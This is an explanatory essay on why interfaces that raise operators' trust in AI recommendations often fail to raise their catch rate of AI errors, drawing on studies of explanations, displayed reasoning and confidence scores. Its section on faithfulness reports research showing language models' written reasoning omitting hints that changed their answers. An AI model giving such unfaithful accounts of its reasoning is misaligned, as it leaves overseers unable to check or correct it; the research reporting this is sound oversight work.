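# Interfaces that raise operator trust without raising operator accuracy

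## Trust, reliance and correct overrides

Many AI systems recommend a decision or take an action while a person watches and can refuse. Lenders, employers and hospitals use such systems, as do programmers who approve some of an AI agent's steps during a long task. The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that they will catch the AI's mistakes. Besides the recommendation, the interface may include an explanation, a confidence score, a friendly persona, a log of steps or an approval button. Many experiments have found that features like these lead people to agree with the AI more, or to feel surer of it, without helping them reject its errors.

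Suppose an AI recommends that a bank's loan officer approve an application, but the recommendation is wrong because the system counted one salary twice. The payslips are in the file, and the officer has the authority to refuse. The officer will turn the loan down if they check the payslips, but approve it if they follow the recommendation. If the bank adds a paragraph of fluent reasons or a "94% confident" label to the screen, the officer may be less inclined to check the payslips, even though the applicant's income hasn't changed.

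The loan officer is an operator, someone who reviews an AI system's output or actions and can accept, change or stop them. Trust is the operator's belief that the AI is right or dependable, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is how often the operator follows the AI. An override is a decision to reject, change or stop what the AI proposes. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

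People tend to use what they trust, but Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people work with automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. An operator may trust a system but have no time to set it up. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

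A person's tendency to trust automation also does not reliably predict whether they will notice its failures. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests.

### Four outcomes and a formula

Each time an operator reviews an AI output, the output is either right or wrong and the operator either accepts or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes.

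| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct acceptance: the decision is right | Wrongful override: the operator spoils a right answer |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance: the error goes through | Correct override: the operator catches the error |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the operator overrides, so it depends only on the bottom row. An operator who overrides 50 of 100 errors has a catch rate of 50%.

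How often operators follow an AI is a poor measure of how good their decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes/no decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the operator follows it seven times, a reliance rate of 70%. All ten final decisions are correct if the operator's three overrides fall on the AI's three errors, but only four are correct if they fall on correct recommendations. Final accuracy doesn't determine the reliance rate either. With this AI, a final accuracy of 70% is compatible with reliance rates from 40% to 100%.

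For a yes/no task, a short formula links the outcomes to overall accuracy:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of correct output that the operator accepts, and c is the catch rate. Then p × a is the share of cases where the AI was right and the operator accepted its output, and (1 − p) × c is the share where the AI was wrong and the operator reversed its output. In a yes/no task, reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one, so every catch is a correct decision.

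That no longer holds with more options, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. If the doctor replaces a share r of the rejected errors with the correct answer, the last term becomes (1 − p) × c × r. If there are five possible diagnoses and the doctor has no idea which of the other four is correct, r is one in four, so 40 catches correct only ten decisions. Catches therefore add less to the accuracy figure, though they can be just as valuable in practice. An operator who stops an AI agent from deleting the wrong database has prevented the damage, even if they don't know what the agent should have done instead.

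### How accuracy can rise while catches fall

Suppose a bank's AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases. With interface A, operators accept 90% of its correct output and catch 50% of its errors. The bank then replaces A with interface B, which has a warmer tone and a tidy rationale under each recommendation. Operators report more trust on a questionnaire. They now accept 97% of correct output and catch about 27% of errors.

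| Per 1,000 cases | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output accepted | 810 | 873 |
| Wrongful overrides | 90 | 27 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 27 |
| Errors let through | 50 | 73 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 90% |

B scores higher on trust and accuracy, two common measures of success, but it also lets through 23 more errors. Accuracy still rises because correct output is nine times as common as incorrect output. Each percentage point added to a raises accuracy by 0.9 points, and each point taken off c lowers it by only 0.1. Operators gained seven points on correct output and lost 23 on errors, so accuracy rose by 6.3 minus 2.3, or four points.

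The AI on its own would also have scored 90%. Under interface B, the operators fix 27 errors but change 27 correct answers to wrong ones, so accuracy stays the same. Under interface A, they lower it to 86%. A manager who looked only at accuracy could reasonably conclude that the AI should work without operators.

The figures for A and B are invented, but the pattern also appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. From the barest display to the fullest, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4% and accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, while the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Across all four displays, the differences in acceptance of correct advice were statistically significant, but the differences in catch rate were not.

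### Moving the threshold and telling cases apart

One way to think about the difference between A and B is to suppose that every case leaves the operator with some doubt. Wrong output tends to leave more doubt than right output because something in it doesn't fit, but some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The operator overrides once the doubt passes a certain level, called the acceptance threshold. Discrimination is the operator's ability to tell correct output from incorrect output, which here means how much more doubt the operator has about the cases that are actually wrong.

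An interface can change how much doubt operators need before they override without changing how well they tell good output from bad. If a reassuring display makes them need more doubt, they will override both good and bad output less often. This accounts for the difference between A and B. Wrongful overrides fell from 90 under A to 27 under B, and caught errors fell from 50 to 27. On the usual statistical model of such judgments, operators' ability to tell good output from bad is almost exactly the same under both, so B need not have given them any new information about individual cases.

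Operators who discriminate better catch more errors without rejecting more correct output. Suppose the bank had left interface A's tone unchanged and put the payslips next to the income figure that the AI used. Suppose also that operators still accept 90% of correct output but now catch 70% of errors. Accuracy is then 88%, two points below interface B, even though operators catch 70 errors, compared with 27 under B. If the same operators became as reluctant to override as they were under B, the model predicts accuracy of about 92% and about 47 errors caught, both higher than under B.

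The extreme case is an operator with no discrimination at all, who accepts a fixed share x of everything without looking. The catch rate is then 1 − x, and the formula reduces to

accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × x

If an AI is right on 90% of two-option decisions, an operator who cannot tell when it is right scores 10% by overriding everything, 50% by tossing a coin and 90% by accepting everything. Anything that makes this operator accept the AI's advice more often raises accuracy, as long as the AI does better than chance. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging a feature by accuracy alone, since accuracy can improve solely because people follow the AI more. They also warn against judging it by reliance alone, since operators who follow the AI too often or too seldom may still, under some conditions, do better than the AI alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for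 Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) scores how often people side with the AI separately from how well they choose when to do so.

The statement that a feature raises trust "without raising accuracy" can mean either that overall accuracy did not improve or that operators got no better at dealing with the AI's errors. Interface B improved overall accuracy but not how well operators dealt with the AI's errors, so the statement is true of it only in the second sense.

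For oversight, the most important measure is how often operators catch the AI's errors. A bank could accept all 900 correct recommendations without human review, and it pays for the review because of the other 100. As the AI improves, overall accuracy also becomes a worse guide to whether the review works. If the AI errs in ten cases out of 1,000, a fall in the catch rate from 50% to zero means five fewer correct decisions, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. Operators would offset that loss by accepting about half a percentage point more of the correct output, and the accuracy figure would not show that they had stopped catching errors.

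B's 90% is still better than 86% where a missed error does no more harm than a wrongful override and someone can correct either later. According to Mishra and colleagues, pushing people toward the AI's answer helps when the AI is more reliable than they are, and can do harm when they are more reliable. The comparison is more complicated when some errors do more harm than others. But a researcher who wants to know whether operators can still stop a bad decision has to report the catch rate separately, and many do not. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, selected because they used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 reported overreliance.

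### Origins in automation research

The difficulty is much older than current AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, observed that engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how far that judgment can be trusted.

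Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a source of information for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Operators also stop checking automation that has worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also did not favor making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

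In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without considering the effect on operators, who are left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so these failures are not always the operator's fault.

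Lee and See applied these ideas to design. One of their cases is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See describe a loop that helps explain such accidents. Even without deception or unusual carelessness, people monitor a system less once they trust it, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

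Lee and See also found that the look of an interface can produce trust with no obvious link to what the system can do. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as its speed, a street address and photographs of the organization. Other studies in their review linked trust to cool colors and a balanced layout. In a target-detection task, more realistic images raised people's trust and made them rely more on the system's cues. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

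Appropriate trust can mean trusting automation more than operators now do. Lee and See contrast the *Royal Majesty* with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks and the alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of the rest, operators will hear about ten false alarms for every real one, so it is understandable if they turn the alarm off.

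Overrides can go wrong in the same way. Interface A's operators wrongly override 90 correct answers to catch 50 errors. Participants in the used-car experiment overrode 30.5% of the advice they saw, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. This kind of distrust tends to persist. Lee and See note that operators mostly learn what automation can do by relying on it, so those who switch it off get little chance to see it work.

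## Explanations and displayed reasoning

An operator can catch an AI's errors without rejecting its correct output only if they can tell the two apart. Designers often try to help by putting an explanation next to the recommendation. The bank in the loan example could choose among several kinds of explanation.

An interface could highlight the parts of a loan application that most affected the recommendation, for example with a bar chart in which a high income counts toward approval and existing debts count against it. On an X-ray, it might place a colored patch over part of the lung. Software estimates each feature's influence from the model's behavior, and two common methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the applicant's features. LIME makes small changes to the input and records how the output changes.

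The bank could instead show similar cases, such as five earlier applicants with comparable files and whether each repaid. It could have a language model write a rationale, a paragraph of reasons. It could also display step-by-step reasoning, the text that many language models now generate before they answer. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini show users a shortened version.

Designers hope that operators will use the explanation to check the recommendation and override it if it is wrong. Suppose a system recommends approving a loan because it counted the applicant's salary twice. The loan officer can catch the error only if the explanation shows the double-counted salary and the officer has the payslips and enough time to look at them. Checking in this way helps the officer tell right recommendations from wrong ones. But the officer may also take a fluent paragraph about stable income and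 modest debts as a sign that the system is reliable, and simply agree. That only makes the officer more likely to accept recommendations, whether they are right or wrong.

Explanations sometimes lead people to override an AI, though more often they lead people to agree with it more. In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as a lender who used an AI's predictions of default risk. They overrode its profit-maximizing recommendation more often when explanations revealed that the AI penalized borrowers who were female or not White. In a second experiment, explanations complemented what participants already knew and improved their accuracy, although participants undervalued them.

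### Reasons with nothing in them

One cause may be that people respond to being given a reason, even an empty one. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked people at a photocopier if they could go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to the request alone, 93% agreed when the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when the person gave a real reason, being in a rush. With 20 pages to copy, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when given the real one.

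In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) compared real explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain no information, in software that recommends meals. The 30 participants reported similar levels of trust in both cases. The study was small, but it points to a problem with trust questionnaires, since users may report as much trust after an empty explanation as after an informative one.

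*Quality Without Usefulness* (Bona et al., 2026) included a placebic control in a test of written explanations for a forecasting model. The presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in four of the five experiments, and in the fifth, accuracy fell from 30% to 15%. The judges in all five were language models, so the results are only suggestive of what human operators would do.

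In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so they could not gain much accuracy simply by following it more often. Participants did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

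### How explained advice changed medical students' answers

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured how much an explanation shifts an opinion someone already holds, which acceptance rates do not show. They tested 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in China, who each worked through 15 cases, making 3,855 decisions in total. Each case described a patient and asked which of five drugs to prescribe. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly. Without help, the students averaged 61.7% on ten questions from the same bank.

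For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, read the AI's advice and then divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded students most for reporting their true beliefs. About half of them saw only the advice, and the rest also saw a written rationale. Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the share of points on the correct drug, so it can change even if the student's top choice stays the same.

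| Points on the correct drug | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| All cases | about 68% | about 71% | +3.3 |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in 73% of cases, average accuracy still rose by 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). The abstract of an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives the two effects as +4.3 and −4.6, which would make the net gain only about 1.9 points, but the draft's table of results has the same 6.3 and 4.9.

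With effects of this size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time, so a hospital that looked only at the average would almost always keep them. Even with explanations, though, the students did slightly worse than the AI. A student who always put all 100 points on the AI's first choice would have averaged about 73%.

Students put few points on the correct drug after wrong advice even when they saw no explanation, but the questions that GPT-4o missed may have been hard for them too. The results for students who favored the correct drug before they saw wrong advice are more informative. These students began with about 80% of their points on the correct drug and ended with 35.7% after a wrong recommendation alone, or 21.3% after one with an explanation. Most of the fall came from the recommendation itself, and the explanation increased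 it by about 14 percentage points. Among students who began with the wrong drug, explanations of correct advice raised the final share of points on the correct drug from 74.6% to 88.4%.

One case shows why reading a rationale carefully may not be enough. The patient was a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack, LDL cholesterol above the target and very high triglycerides, another type of blood fat. GPT-4o gave 70% to atorvastatin, a statin, and 30% to fenofibrate, which works mainly on triglycerides. In its rationale, it repeated the man's lab values correctly, described both drugs and concluded that statins should come first in very high-risk patients. A student could check every lab value against the case notes and find nothing wrong, but the difficulty was deciding which problem to treat first, and the lab values alone did not settle that.

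### The accuracy that students gave the AI credit for

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was, without asking them. They used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a probability. Call the AI's accuracy μ. If the drug that the AI names is correct, the AI had a chance of μ of naming it. If another drug is correct, the AI had a chance of (1 − μ)/4 of naming this particular wrong one, assuming that its errors spread evenly over the four wrong options. The advice should therefore change the odds that the named drug is correct as follows:

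new odds = old odds × μ ÷ ((1 − μ)/4)

When the AI is right 73% of the time (μ = 0.73), its advice multiplies the odds by about 10.8. A student who has no idea and gives each drug 20% starts with odds of 1 to 4 and should finish with odds of 2.7 to 1, which is 73%. A student who starts at 30% should finish at about 82%. The formula can also be used backward to infer how much a student relied on the AI. A student who goes from 20% to 88% has treated the AI as if it were right 88% of the time, even if they give a different figure on a questionnaire.

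On average, students treated explained advice as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, both above the true 73%. Students who saw advice alone treated it as 83.9% and 75.8% accurate, respectively. Explanations therefore added 3.4 points when the advice was wrong and 4.3 points when it was right. Those 4.3 points are only part of the 15-point gap between 88.2% and 73% that the paper's abstract stresses.

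An implied accuracy above 73% can be reasonable, because the calculation assumes that students cannot tell which recommendations are right. A student who reads a correct recommendation and then remembers the relevant guideline has good reason to move further than the formula allows. Treating wrong advice as 79.2% accurate is harder to justify. The gap between how students treated right and wrong advice also barely changed, from 8.1 points without explanations to 9.0 points with them. This is consistent with a change in how readily students accepted any advice, with little change in how well they told good advice from bad.

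Khanna and colleagues go further and argue that explanations made students worse at discerning bad advice. They point out that explanations increased the size of students' revisions more after wrong advice than after right advice. But right advice often repeats what a student already believes, which leaves less to revise, so this is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. The evidence that students became overconfident is clearer. With explanations, their confidence after wrong advice rose from 0.840 to 0.886 on a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly) to 1 (complete certainty), while the points they gave the correct drug fell.

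About half of the students saw one recommended drug, and the others saw two drugs with a probability for each. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy in both groups, by 3.1 percentage points with one drug and by 6.6 with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing story can replace the doubt that a probability expresses, but given the standard errors, the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Among students who read an explanation of wrong advice, those who saw probabilities still put a larger share of their points on the correct drug (11.6% against 7.3%), perhaps because the second drug on the screen was sometimes the correct one.

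The paper concludes that regulators should not require explanations for every recommendation. It proposes showing explanations only when the AI is confident, or only to less skilled doctors. It calculates from the experimental results that such rules would do more good, but it did not test either rule on students.

### When a wrong answer comes with a good explanation

People who are guessing often hesitate or hedge, which gives their listeners a clue. A language model writes its rationale from the case and its own answer, and Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that the prose is equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. If so, operators can't use the quality of the prose to catch errors. An explanation can help an operator tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to be noticeably worse when the answer is wrong.

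*Fool Me Once* (2024) examined the quality of AI explanations separately from the correctness of the advice. 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with AI advice, either alone or with one of three types of explanation. Explanations improved their performance when good explanations came with correct advice and bad ones with incorrect advice. They performed worse when the advice was correct but the explanation contained many inaccuracies. A correct explanation could also lead them to agree with wrong advice. For example, an AI might accurately describe a shadow on the lung but draw the wrong diagnosis from it.

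Even an explanation that exposes a model's fault may not help an operator who does not know how to interpret it. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, clinicians worked with deliberately biased models, and the explanations showed the models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. According to Michigan Engineering, the clinicians' performance fell with the biased models, and the explanations did not help it recover.

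Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from misleading explanations in some cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied how members of the public and primary care doctors identified skin conditions with AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, for the public, explanations from a language model produced the largest improvement when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest decline when it was wrong, about 21%. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. But Xu and colleagues also found that both groups did worse on cases where the AI was wrong if they saw its suggestion first.

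Explanations may harm novices without helping them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 inexperienced medical students in which misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it. The students' confidence also did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

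Khanna and colleagues' results at first seem to be the opposite of the dermatology study's. In an exploratory analysis, they grouped students by ability and by their confidence before seeing the advice. Able but unsure students lost the most from explanations of wrong advice (12.4 points) and gained only 3.6 points from explanations when the advice was right, which left them about 0.7 points worse off overall. Weak but confident students gained 14.9 points from explanations of right advice and lost 3.7 points when the advice was wrong.

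Part of this pattern comes from how much each group had to lose. After wrong advice without an explanation, the able but unsure students still had 22.4% of their points on the correct drug, while the weak but confident students had only 8.6% and so could not have lost 12.4 points. The able students were also less experienced than the doctors who resisted bad advice in the dermatology study. Skilled operators who doubt their own judgment may well be the most vulnerable, but these results don't show that skilled operators in general are.

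Making explanations less persuasive may not make operators more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment that varied how persuasive the rationales were. Accuracy was much the same with persuasive rationales, unpersuasive ones and a bare prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that more persuasive rationales may have made people slower to decide and worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. If that result holds up, persuasive text can impair this ability as well as lower people's doubts.

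Experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues (2026) show the risk of reading too much into results of this kind. *The Persuasion Paradox*, the first version of their paper, argued that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence in AI and reliance on it. As SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts, people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations and 37.5% when they saw only its estimated probability of being right. In August 2026 the researchers published a revision under a new title, with the same two percentages, but reported that the differences among the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055). A 21-point gap would matter a great deal if real, but the data neither establish it nor rule it out. The revised abstract concludes that "no single support strategy is universally effective."

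### Knowledge that the AI lacks

Companies often keep a person in charge because that person has information the AI lacks. A loan officer, for example, may have met the applicant or heard that the applicant's employer is about to close. An explanation could make such information more useful by showing what the AI used, so the officer can see what it left out.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people recruited online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The correct decisions came from a formula that gave the most weight to personality fit, and participants saw ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For each candidate, they made a decision on their own, saw the recommendation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then made a final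 decision. They earned money for each correct decision.

In the first 20 rounds, both participants and the AI saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. One group saw the AI's recommendation without any reasoning, a second saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

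| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group followed the AI less once they knew more than it did, and their accuracy improved. Those who saw the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance less, and their accuracy improved less. They had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so they were not simply using it to avoid thinking about the candidate. The amount of reasoning shown made little difference to how much participants agreed with the AI.

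Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning crowds out what people know. The later gain could also be smaller because reasoning had already improved accuracy modestly in the first phase, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Extensive reasoning raised agreement with the AI by 2.0 points in the first phase. If it worked only by moving people to the AI's answer, it raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, even if the AI was right every time. The later gain was 3.2 points smaller than without reasoning, so final accuracy in the second phase would still be at least 1.2 points lower. For brief reasoning, the same calculation gives a loss of at least 0.7 points. These losses are small and come from an artificial task, but they occurred when participants had the best possible reason to override the AI.

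A field experiment suggests the same for judgments that are hard to check. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. They had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 real entries to a global health challenge and decide whether each was good enough for the next round. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports a total of 3,002 screening decisions.

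Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When the AI rejected an entry on objective grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed its recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones, and the effect was similar for experts and volunteers. A plausible reason is that screeners can check a factual claim against the application, but not a claim that an idea lacks promise.

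Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse activity. Screeners who clicked more when the AI rejected an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to read. This pattern fits the hoped-for sequence of explanation, check and override, but it does not prove that checking caused the overrides, because a screener who had already decided to overrule the AI might have clicked around for evidence to support that decision.

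In two accounts of AI-assisted screening, rationales led screeners to follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions over bare recommendations. The accounts differ on whether explained advice is better than no advice. In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues report that AI recommendations, with or without rationales, produced better decisions than people working alone. They also found signs that rationales may lead screeners to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes newer results in which bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not. In those results, rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, including for entries that an independent panel of experts would have let through.

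### Whether the text matches how the AI reached its answer

Operators usually take an explanation as an account of why the AI made its recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if that account is accurate. Feature scores such as SHAP at least come from measurements of the model's behavior, although they simplify it, whereas a written rationale is more output from the same language model. Lane and colleagues describe such rationales as plausible narratives that fit the recommendation, and warn that they give no real insight into how the model works internally. If the model writes the rationale after choosing its answer, the rationale cannot have influenced the choice.

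Step-by-step reasoning comes before the answer and can influence it, but it may still omit a factor that affected the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested models with example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then picked A more often on new questions and wrote explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

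Later models trained to reason before answering have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the options. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so an operator could not have used length as a sign of honesty. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may be different for current models.

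An unfaithful explanation can make a careful operator miss an error. Suppose the bank's AI scored the applicant mainly by postcode but wrote a rationale about income and debts. The officer checks both figures, finds them correct and approves the loan, because neither figure could reveal the problem. Other errors are easier to catch, even from an unfaithful rationale. If it quotes the doubled income, the officer can compare that figure with the payslips, whether or not the AI used it in its recommendation.

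The reasoning shown on screen may also differ from the reasoning the model generated. In the hiring experiment, Chen and colleagues considered Gemini's full reasoning too long to show, so they had a language model rewrite it. Participants who thought they were watching the AI make up its mind were reading this rewrite. For the extensive version, the researchers asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, in prose that sounded as if the writer were still working it out. For the brief version, they asked for a shortened extract that ended in a clear decision and did not call the case difficult.

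Chen and colleagues thought an AI's raw reasoning might help people judge it because the reasoning contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty. Their editing probably removed many of these. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the polished summaries that many products display, but people who saw the original doubts and false starts might have overridden the AI more often.

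## Confidence scores, hedged wording and answer length

An AI's raw reasoning may contain signs of doubt, but operators have to notice them. A designer can also make the interface show doubt directly, with a score such as "94% confident" or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This helps operators only if the AI is wrong more often when the display shows more doubt.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the AI is right. If a bank's AI attaches "90% confident" to 200 recommendations and 180 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 150 are right, the label overstates its accuracy by 15 percentage points. To put the overall mismatch in one figure, researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They group cases by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving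 larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (n ÷ N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of cases in a group and N is the total. If an AI gives 600 cases a score of 90% and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other 400 a score of 60% and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

### When a score can improve overrides

A confidence score can help operators override the right cases only if the AI's right answers tend to have higher scores than its wrong ones, and operators do better than the AI on the cases with low scores.

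Well-calibrated confidence scores don't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones. If an AI is right 75% of the time and shows "75% confident" on every recommendation, its calibration error is zero, but the score doesn't help the operator decide which ones to override. Researchers measure this separation with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

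A low confidence score doesn't give the operator a better answer. If a well-calibrated AI is 60% confident in its answer to a yes/no question, an operator who overrides it only because of the low score will be right 40% of the time.

In a hypothetical example, the bank's AI handles 1,000 yes/no cases and is perfectly calibrated. It gives half of them a confidence score of 90% and the other half a score of 60%. Operators also find the 60% cases hard.

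| | Score of 90% (500 cases) | Score of 60% (500 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 450 | 300 |
| Operators alone are right | 425 | 275 |
| They disagree and the AI is right | 50 | 100 |
| They disagree and the operator is right | 25 | 75 |

Operators decide alone first and then see the AI's recommendation. If they can't see its confidence scores, they switch to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. If they can see the scores, they switch in 60% of disagreements on high-confidence cases and 20% on low-confidence ones.

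| Per 1,000 cases | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on confident cases | 30 | 45 |
| Switches on doubtful cases | 70 | 35 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 70 |
| Wrongful overrides | 90 | 100 |
| Right decisions | 720 | 720 |

The operators responded to the score as its designers hoped, but their accuracy didn't change. In each group of cases, confident and doubtful, the AI is right in 25 more disagreements than the operators are. The operators therefore gain five right decisions by switching to the AI's answer more often on confident cases, and lose five by switching less often on doubtful ones. They catch more errors on the doubtful cases (60 instead of 45) but fewer on the confident ones (10 instead of 15).

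The score would raise accuracy if operators knew something about the doubtful cases that the AI didn't. If they got 350 of those cases right on their own and were right in 125 of their 200 disagreements with the AI, the same change in switching would raise the number of correct decisions from 765 to 780, more than the AI (750) or the operators (775) would get right alone.

### Experiments with numerical scores

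The best-known experiment on this question is by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, using eight attributes such as age and occupation. Participants earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they worked through 40 more. In each case, they made a prediction, saw information about the AI's prediction and chose whether to keep their own prediction or use the AI's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

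Participants who saw the scores switched to the AI's prediction more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore changed reliance as intended, but did not significantly change the accuracy of final decisions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75%. They seldom disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, so they had little to gain by switching. When its confidence was low, participants were also unsure, and their own predictions were no better than the AI's.

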